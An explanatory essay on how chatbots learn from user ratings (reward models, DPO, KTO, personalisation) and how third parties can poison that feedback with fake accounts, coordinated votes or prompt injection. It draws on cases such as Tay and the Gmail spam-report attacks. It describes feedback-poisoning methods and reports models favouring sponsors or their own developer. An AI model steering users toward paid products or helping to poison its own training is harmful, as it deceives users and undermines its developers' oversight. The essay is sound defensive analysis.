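# Personalising AI models with user feedback and the risk of manipulation by third parties

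## How a user's rating changes a model

Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, programs that write text piece by piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities. After releasing a model to the public, its developer can keep adjusting it with user feedback. This is any reaction from an ordinary user that the developer turns into a training signal, such as a thumbs-up, a suggested edit that the user kept or an annoyed reply. Developers use this feedback to improve their models' general quality and to personalise them, which means fitting a model's behaviour to one person or group. People who rate dishonestly can submit feedback in the same way.

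The developer decides which reactions to record, how to turn them into training data and when to release the updated model. The user writes prompts (the messages a model responds to) and reacts to the responses. A third party is anyone else who tries to change what the model tells that user, such as a seller who wants the model to recommend a product or a group with a political cause. Third parties cannot normally access the developer's training data, but most can open an account, which lets them write prompts and react to responses like any other user.

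*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an account holder who can choose only the prompt and the rating, while the model writes every response. The account holder therefore cannot write a false response and upvote it, but can ask the model to pick one of two given sentences at random, wait for the wanted one, and upvote that. Hillel and colleagues changed models' answers in this way. This is called feedback poisoning, which means giving dishonest feedback so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

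### From the button to the next release

When someone asks a chatbot how to treat a wine stain on a carpet and gives the answer a thumbs-up, the system logs the rating along with the conversation around it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on that entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the link protects privacy, but it could also make it harder to notice during training that fifty ratings came from one account, unless somebody counted them beforehand. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so consumer accounts are the main source of this feedback.

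The rating passes from the log into a training set. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for Meta's chatbot, where users can hold down on a response and attach a heart, or "Love". Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Meta's team built a set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label of 1 (Love) or 0 (no Love). They raised the share of Loves to 10%, a hundred times the share in ordinary traffic, because a model learns little from a label that rarely appears in its training data. This gives the few people who press the heart an influence on training far out of proportion to their number.

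Meta's team then trained a second, smaller model to predict the chance that a response would get a Love, and used its predictions to train the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses, the scoring model picked the best, and training made responses like it more likely. The training also used separate scores for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The Love score had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.

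User ratings can affect a model twice, first in training and then in the decision to release it. Meta tested its two versions against an unchanged one with live users, on at least a million prompts each, and Loves rose by 9.7% and 28%. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI runs automated tests, safety tests and hands-on sessions with its own experts. The company then shows the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. GitHub similarly has its engineers use its coding assistant internally before a trial on a small share of real requests.

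How long this process takes varies widely. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about the first year after launch. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding tool Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Cursor still runs automated tests before each release, but five hours leaves little time for a person to read through the data and notice anything odd.

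### Ratings, kept edits and annoyed replies

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback: the user means it as a verdict. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the developer infers a verdict. (Han and colleagues call even Love reactions implicit, but a heart that somebody deliberately attaches to a response belongs with the ratings.)

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, learns from implicit feedback, which is whether a programmer accepts or ignores the code it suggests. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 25%. A model trained on this reward learns to show nothing when acceptance is less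 likely than that. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer, which makes larger changes, Cursor tracks whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied message afterwards.

In chat, the main implicit signal is the user's next message, which is plentiful but hard to interpret. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and found that 82% carried no clear verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) classed 1.25% of user messages in the same collection as praise and 26.5% as renewed attempts with feedback. Much of the gap between 17% and 26.5% probably comes from definitions, since the second figure includes messages that merely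 refine the request.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that some positive feedback came from users who had just talked a model into breaking its rules and were encouraging it to continue. Users also complain about correct refusals. Peng and colleagues found and fixed about 572 such complaints in a dataset of roughly 186,000 examples, or 0.3%. When they trained without the fix, their smaller scoring model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where the right response is to help, rose from 72% to 97%. This is one small model on one benchmark, and the users behind those 572 labels were presumably just annoyed, but the result shows that a small number of labels can change a narrow behaviour when they all favour the same response.

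Developers had less of this trouble when they relied on paid annotators. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that even these contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Some of the prompts they judged came from customers, and OpenAI used at most 200 per user ID, which limited how much any one customer could shape the data.

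Unlike hired raters, ordinary users aren't screened and don't follow instructions, and a few have their own motives. But they are the people the model is for, and there are many more of them than hired raters. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that those from ten times as many users produced models that scored better. A developer who excludes unvetted users to keep out bad data loses some of that benefit.

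### Training with a reward model

Preference tuning trains a model to be more likely to give responses people preferred and less likely to give those they rejected. The older method uses a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate a response. Meta's Love predictor is an example of a reward model.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a winner and a loser. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

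$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards higher scores. Left alone, this would push the model into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

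$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and responses, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

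A dishonest rating in this system affects the AI model indirectly. It slightly changes the reward model, which then scores many responses that nobody rated. This can weaken the rating's effect or spread it to other responses, depending on what the reward model has generalised from it.

### DPO: learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective above has an exact solution: the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

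$$r(x,y) = \beta\,s(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad s(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The shift $s(x,y)$ measures how much more likely that response is now than under the reference model.

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

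$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(x,y_w) - \beta\,s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of rated pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The margin, $m$, is the quantity inside $\sigma$. It is positive when training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. In the wine stain example, the user chose "Blot it" and rejected "Rub it". Suppose the reference model gives "Blot it" a probability of 0.30 and "Rub it" 0.60, and $\beta$ is set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

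| Point in training | "Blot it" | "Rub it" | Margin $m$ | Loss | Strength $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Later still | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the middle row, the probability of "Blot it" has doubled and that of "Rub it" has halved. The margin is log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, and the strength has dropped from 0.50 to 0.20. By the last row, where the model clearly prefers the chosen answer, the same example barely changes the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this reduction in strength could make a model's text incoherent.

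The push weakens according to how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it starts at 0.50 even for a pair that the reference model already ranked correctly. If a developer takes a fresh reference model for each round of training, the strength returns to 0.50 at the start of each round. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the three strengths would be 0.50, 0.47 and 0.43, so the push would fade much more slowly.

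A dishonest rater who repeats a vote that the model has already absorbed has less effect each time, while a vote against what the model has learned has a stronger effect. For example, if somebody marked "Rub it" as the better answer at the middle stage, that pair would push the model with a strength of 0.80.

### KTO: learning from single ratings

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and a thumbs-up comes with only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for that case. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point inspired it. The loss is

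$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(s(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the user rated } y \text{ good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s(x,y))\big) & \text{if the user rated } y \text{ bad}\end{cases}$$

The dataset $D$ now contains single rated responses. The shift $s(x,y)$ is defined as in DPO. The baseline $z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average shift over responses the model might give. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable responses, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to $y$. $\beta$ controls how quickly an example loses influence as its shift moves away from the baseline.

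The baseline $z_0$ provides a point of comparison in place of the missing second response. If training makes a well-rated response more likely only by moving the whole model far from where it began, $z_0$ rises as well and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn something more specific about the response. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the shifts and replacing a negative average with zero.

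Good and bad ratings seldom come in equal numbers, and the $\lambda$ weights correct for that. The recommended total weight of the good ratings is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good rating for every ten bad ones, the weight on each bad rating, $\lambda_U$, stays at 1, and the weight on each good rating, $\lambda_D$, rises to between 10 and 15. With this correction, Ethayarajh and colleagues matched or beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model even after discarding 90% of the good examples. In the one-to-ten case, the correction also gives each thumbs-up at least as much weight as ten thumbs-downs, whoever gave it.

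In DPO, a pair that contradicts what the model has learned changes the model more, whereas in KTO a rating far out of line with the model has little effect. This is because an example's effect in KTO is greatest when its shift equals $z_0$ and fades towards zero in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as some protection against mislabelled data, at the risk of ignoring examples that are hard but right. It is weak protection against someone who knows about it, and Hillel and colleagues deliberately used prompts that left the shift near zero at the start, where an upvote changes the model most.

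### Where the feedback ends up

All three methods change weights, but they need not change everybody's. A system can keep what it learns from a rating in four places.

| Where the system keeps it | What changes | Who is affected by a dishonest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shared by all | The model itself | Every user of the next release |
| Weights for a group | An add-on to the model for that group | Everyone the system serves with that add-on |
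| Weights for one user | An add-on for one account | That user |
| Saved memories or a profile | Text the system gives the model along with a request | That user |

A shared update changes the weights that users share, so one user's rating can affect the responses that strangers get. Meta's Love training, OpenAI's ChatGPT updates and Cursor's releases every five hours are all shared updates.

Group and individual weights are usually adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model that stays frozen. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each style of help, such as warm or impersonal and concise or thorough. A separate component reads each request and chooses which adapter to use. The feedback in their experiments came from other language models and simulated students, so no real user could have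 given a dishonest rating. If a developer trained such adapters on public ratings, a dishonest vote on the "concise" adapter would affect everyone who seemed to want a short answer, a group with no fixed membership. An adapter for a company would affect a more clearly defined group. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, where the raters and the people affected would be mostly colleagues.

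Per-user state is whatever a system stores for one user alone, such as an adapter or a set of saved notes. A dishonest rating that changes only this state mostly hurts the person who gave it, so users have no motive to give one. To manipulate the state, a third party would have to get into the user's account or insert something into what the system stores.

Saved notes are already common in products. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that the "auto memory" in Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) covers a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the system had created without the user asking. Nobody rates these notes before they affect answers,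 and users are unlikely to correct a note they don't know exists.

Feedback tied to one user's profile can still change the model for other users. Jin and colleagues summarised each user's past conversations in a short description and trained a model with a version of the DPO loss in which every probability depends on that description as well as the prompt. All users share the resulting weights, so a dishonest user of such a system would be training how the model responds to other people with similar descriptions. A system could also use one thumbs-up twice, by recording that the user likes short answers and by including the same conversation in the next shared update.

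## Why the same ratings can protect a model and expose it

Shared updates could make a model harder to manipulate, because many people correct it, or easier, because strangers can reach it. The argument that developers face a trade-off has four premises:

1. When many users rate a model, each of them has less say over it.
2. A model learns to withstand attacks from the ratings that people give during attacks.
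3. If a system learns from anyone, anyone can change it.
4. Telling honest ratings from coordinated ones is costly.

If all four are true, letting the public rate a model raises its resistance to some kinds of manipulation and lowers it to others. Resistance is how little the model's behaviour changes in response to a given amount of dishonest feedback or manipulative input. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger.

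Calling a model "more immune" to manipulation can mean that no single rater can change it much, that it behaves well with hostile users, or that it serves its users rather than advertisers or its developer. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For instance, a model with a million raters could be hard for any one of them to change but still recommend whatever its developer wants to sell.

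### Dilution, and where it fails

OpenAI's 40 or so contractors for InstructGPT each had, on average, about 2.5% of the influence over what counted as a good answer. If a million users each rate once, each has 0.0001%. Spreading influence this thinly protects qualities that matter in nearly every conversation, such as politeness, but it is much less effective for questions that few people ask.

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000,000 honest ratings, of which only 50 concern which of two cleaning products is safe on a wool carpet. A seller then uses fake accounts to add 200 dishonest ratings on that question. These make up 0.02% of all the ratings, but 80% of the ratings on that question (200 out of 250).

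Suppose the honest raters preferred the right answer by 45 to 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to this question alone would give the right answer a lead of log(45/5) = 2.20 points. Adding the seller's 200 dishonest ratings changes the count to 45 to 205, and the wrong answer then leads by log(205/45) = 1.52 points. Now suppose the seller had used those 200 ratings against politeness instead. All one million honest ratings bear on politeness, and 90% of them favour it, so its lead would have fallen only from 2.197 to 2.195.

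In practice, a reward model also generalises from ratings on similar questions. If another 5,000 honest ratings on cleaning products influenced the answer equally, the dishonest share would drop to about 4%. But generalisation doesn't always add enough honest ratings to prevent manipulation, since Hillel and colleagues changed models' answers.

Real votes can be this sensitive too. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a dataset of 50,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes after the fact, and rankings are most fragile when the leaders are nearly tied, so an attacker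 couldn't count on having this much influence. The result is also only indirect evidence about training, because a leaderboard gives each model a single score, while a reward model scores individual responses. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were notably more stable.

Music recommendation is a closer parallel because users' data trains the system. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studied users who agreed to place a new song at chosen points in their own playlists. With as few as 60 playlists, they could get the system to recommend the song up to 25 times as often as it appeared in the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a single altered playlist has little effect, and that other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. Dilution by other users' data therefore protected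 the system against one person but not a small group, and the platform would have seen little change in overall quality to alert it.

### Who can change a system that learns from everyone

*Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a theory in which the influence of such groups grows with the share of participants who coordinate. In the carpet example, that share is 0.0002 across all ratings and 0.8 on the one question. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops ways for a group to use data it can observe to estimate how much effect it would have before it risks acting.

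Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who disagree about what a good response is. They called a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting their preferences, and measured success by the raters' average satisfaction with the resulting model. None of the existing methods they examined was strategyproof. In the worst case for one of them, a single rater could bring average satisfaction close to zero even though a very good result was available. The rater could do this by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the responses that no rater, including the dishonest one, cared about.

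Full protection against manipulation can greatly reduce how satisfied people are with the model. In the worst case, any strategyproof method provably achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. With 40 raters, that limit is 2.5%. The proof treats training as an election in which the candidates are possible responses. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly when hardly anybody likes either candidate.

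This is a worst case, and the problem is less severe under some extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of what the raters appear to want, which limits how much anyone gains by exaggerating. Under their assumptions, the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies another limit on manipulation. A rater who slightly prefers one kind of response might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but can exaggerate by choosing it every time. If raters already choose what they prefer every time, they can't exaggerate and can only misreport by choosing the response they like less. In that limiting case, training with a reward model approaches a strategyproof voting rule.

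Neither result helps much against the carpet seller. A median doesn't depend on how extreme a minority's ratings are, but the 200 fake accounts are a majority of those who rated the question. Strategyproofness means that each voter does best by voting honestly, which is already true of an election between two candidates, and someone can still rig that election with fake ballots. So the premise that anyone can change an open system is too strong for a lone rater on a popular question, but it seems right for anyone with enough accounts or allies on an obscure one.

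### What hostile conversations taught BlenderBot

The best evidence on hardening comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. Meta planned to train on this feedback in large batches, so a rating couldn't change the live model immediately.

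The result was BlenderBot 3x. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants had adversarial conversations, in which they tried to trick the chatbot or sent it abuse. The team counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 26% of the conversations in the subset they analysed were adversarial. Publicity probably contributed, since an earlier trial, before the press coverage, had attracted much less hostility.

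To check the users' feedback, the team showed some of the chatbot's messages to crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided.

| User's reaction to the message | Crowdworkers called it good: standard conversations | Crowdworkers called it good: adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
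| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Even in adversarial conversations, users tended to like better-than-average messages and dislike worse-than-average ones. Xu and colleagues infer that much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine. It was also noisy, as crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users marked as nonsensical. In an earlier check, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Agreement on dislikes was easier to reach because a message counted as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it.

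Vetted judgements from crowdworkers were more useful per rating than users' feedback. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user ratings was 80.7% accurate at predicting whether crowdworkers would call a message good, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgements was 88.8% accurate. Adding a filtered version of the users' ratings to the crowdworkers' data raised accuracy to 89.2%.

Xu and colleagues then used a reward model to label the chatbot's messages as good or bad, and trained the chatbot to write more like the good ones and less like the bad ones. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Real users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%. But the crowdworkers compared the models only on conversations that the team considered safe up to that point, so their ratings show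 that the chatbot got better at ordinary conversation but provide little evidence about how it handles attacks.

The team tested attacks separately, on a smaller version with 3 billion parameters. They had several models continue real conversations at four levels of hostility and measured how often the responses were safe.

| Model | Safe responses, calm conversations | Safe responses, most hostile conversations |
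|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, small version | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| With training on good and bad messages | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| With purpose-written safe replies as well | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on good and bad messages didn't make the model safer with hostile users, although the reward model that chose those messages had learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets as well as users. Xu and colleagues suggest that this reward model mixed safety with many other qualities, and that some of the messages it labelled good were unsafe.

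The team improved the results by replacing each unsafe chatbot message with a specially written reply that named the sensitive topic and offered to talk about something else. They also trained the model not to use such replies in safe conversations. The 99.6% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same safety filter picked out the unsafe messages for training and graded the results.

The hostile conversations were still valuable. When the team retrained the safety filter with annotated messages from the public website, its score for detecting unsafe messages there rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old filter had been running on the website, so the unsafe messages in the data were ones it had missed. Attackers provided realistic examples, and the developer and its paid workers decided what a good response looked like. The premise about hardening is therefore more plausible for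 conversations than for ratings. A developer can get this benefit without training on the public's ratings if it collects prompts from everyone and judgements only from people it has vetted, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### Telling honest raters from dishonest ones

The BlenderBot data also shows why honest ratings are hard to separate from dishonest ones. Honest users often disagree with crowdworkers, so disagreement alone doesn't identify a liar. Excluding everyone who was rude would discard a lot of genuine feedback and still miss a seller whose accounts are all polite. Checking messages by hand took three paid workers per message.

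A user's history helps identify bad feedback. Shuster and colleagues found that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others, and filters that looked for these repeat "trolls" did better in their tests than filters that judged each message alone. Abuse is easier to detect than lies because an abusive message is recognisable on its own. A dishonest rating on the carpet question looks the same as an honest mistake until someone notices that 200 accounts gave it. The playlist users were even harder to object to because their playlists were real.

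### Do ratings make a model loyal to its users?

User ratings may protect a model because users can mark down responses that serve someone else's interests, and a model that learns from those ratings should learn to avoid such responses. BlenderBot 3's menu had an option for this, "Looks like Spam / Ads", which users chose for 0.12% of the largest version's messages. Researchers don't appear to have tested the argument directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with user ratings and one without, and comparing whom they favour. The indirect evidence mostly points the other way.

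Users can mark an answer down only for problems they notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that either contained no advertising, worked unlabelled product recommendations into its answers, or included such recommendations with a small "Sponsored" link. Participants rated the chatbot before anyone mentioned advertising, and they found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. Participants called the practice manipulative once they learned about the ads, but by then a real user would already have given the answer a thumbs-up.

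Ratings could also affect where a model puts its ads. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 judgements on answers that differed only in the position of an ad. People preferred unlabelled ads late within the answer and labelled ads after it. A small model trained on these judgements with DPO predicted people's choices better than eight leading models did, so the preference is clear enough to train on. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of unlabelled ads would presumably get one that blends ads into its answers. Nobody in the study could choose an answer without an ad, so it doesn't show that people want ads. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT's ads appear below its responses, which at least keeps them out of the text that users rate.

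Models trained on human preferences can still favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights. The standing instructions suggested, but didn't require, favouring airlines that paid a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight, at nearly twice the price, more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Preference tuning clearly didn't ensure that the models put the user's interests first, though one could argue that they were just following the business that deployed them, as developers intend. The wide range suggests that a lot depends on how each developer trains its model.

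Loyalty to the developer is harder for users to notice. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favourably to stories about their own developer than to stories about the other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effects were small (xAI's was the largest, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 means total favouritism), and detecting them took a large statistical comparison. Someone who reads a single answer about xAI can't see the bias, so they have no reason to rate the answer lower. Even if users did notice, the developer decides how much their ratings count in training.

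### Does better design remove the trade-off?

One could object that the trade-off comes from poor design. A developer could limit each update to the user who gave the feedback, or keep shared updates but give more weight to trustworthy raters.

Confining updates to the user who gave the feedback prevents one person's ratings from changing the model for others. The carpet seller's 200 ratings would affect 200 fake accounts and no real customers. But confinement also gives up dilution, because a personal model learns from one person and nobody else can outvote that person's mistakes. Any hardening also benefits only the user who was attacked. Confinement therefore suits matters of taste, such as the length of answers, better than matters of fact, where other people's corrections are useful. A developer can combine the two approaches by personalising style for each user and training everyone's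 model on vetted judgements about facts and safety. This avoids much of the trade-off, but the model doesn't learn facts from the public.

Weighting raters by trustworthiness is meant to overcome the difficulty of telling honest ratings from coordinated ones. In the carpet example, suppose the developer recognises all 50 honest raters and gives each a weight of *w*, while each fake account keeps a weight of 1. The right answer wins if 45*w* is greater than 5*w* + 200, so any weight above 5 is enough. But if 40 of the 200 fake accounts also pass as trustworthy, the wrong answer has 45*w* + 160 against 45*w* for the right one, and no weight is high enough. Weighting therefore works only if the developer can reliably identify trustworthy accounts, and on an obscure question very few errors are enough to defeat it. It also gives a smaller group more influence, which reverses some of the dilution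 and makes trusted accounts more valuable to steal or buy.

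## Coordinated abuse of systems that learn from the public

Coordinated abuse is feedback poisoning by several people or accounts acting together. Groups were submitting dishonest ratings long before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons. Most of the documented cases involve spam filters, app stores and public votes on AI models, and they give some idea of how realistic the carpet seller's attack is and how many accounts it would take.

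### Skewing, weaponised feedback and fake accounts

In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes two ways attackers try to exploit feedback. In model skewing, they shift the boundary between what a model accepts and rejects so that their own material gets through. In feedback weaponisation, they use reports or ratings to make a system treat someone else's good content as bad. The carpet seller would be skewing a model by upvoting one product, and weaponising feedback by marking down every answer that recommended a competitor.

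An attacker can pursue either aim with a fake-account attack, posing as many users to gain more influence. Computer security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Bursztein reports that attackers buy accounts on busy black markets, and that demand has grown because many websites limit what a single account can do.

Prompt injection attacks a model without changing its weights. Somebody hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text while helping a user may follow it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), call an attack causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it only sends crafted inputs to a trained system. Skewing and weaponised feedback are causative when a model trains on the ratings, while prompt injection is closer to an exploratory attack.

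Poisoning web text is also causative, but the attacker publishes pages in the hope that a developer will collect them for training, whereas a rater judges responses the model has already written. Honest users can outvote a dishonest rater by rating similar responses, but nobody votes on web pages before a developer copies them.

### What Tay did and didn't learn

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that the chatbot would get smarter and more personalised the more people chatted with it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, says Microsoft deleted the worst posts before taking Tay offline in less than 16 hours.

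Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but admitted a "critical oversight" about this particular attack. It didn't describe the vulnerability.

Tay became the standard example of a model that learned abuse from the public, but it's unclear how much it learned. Many of its offensive posts came from users who told it to repeat after them. Repeating a dictated sentence doesn't require learning, and one user acting alone could make Tay do it. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built this ability in or Tay learned it.

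Other posts are harder to explain this way. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Those posts could have come from what Tay learned from other users, from its original training data, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. To find out, someone would have had to ask Tay the same questions from a new account before and after the attack, and nobody outside Microsoft can do that now.

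Tay therefore shows that a hostile group can find a public chatbot's weaknesses within hours, even when the chatbot was tested beforehand, but it is weak evidence that such a group can retrain one.

### Gmail's filter and CNN's app

Gmail's spam filter is a clearer case because the attackers' motive and their lie are both obvious. Users can report a message as spam or not spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of their spam as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

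He doesn't say how far any of these attempts moved the filter. They show that professional attackers thought the method was worth their time, but not that it worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one part wouldn't necessarily have let the spam through. (Bursztein advises developers to make sure that a small group of users can't supply a large share of the training data.)

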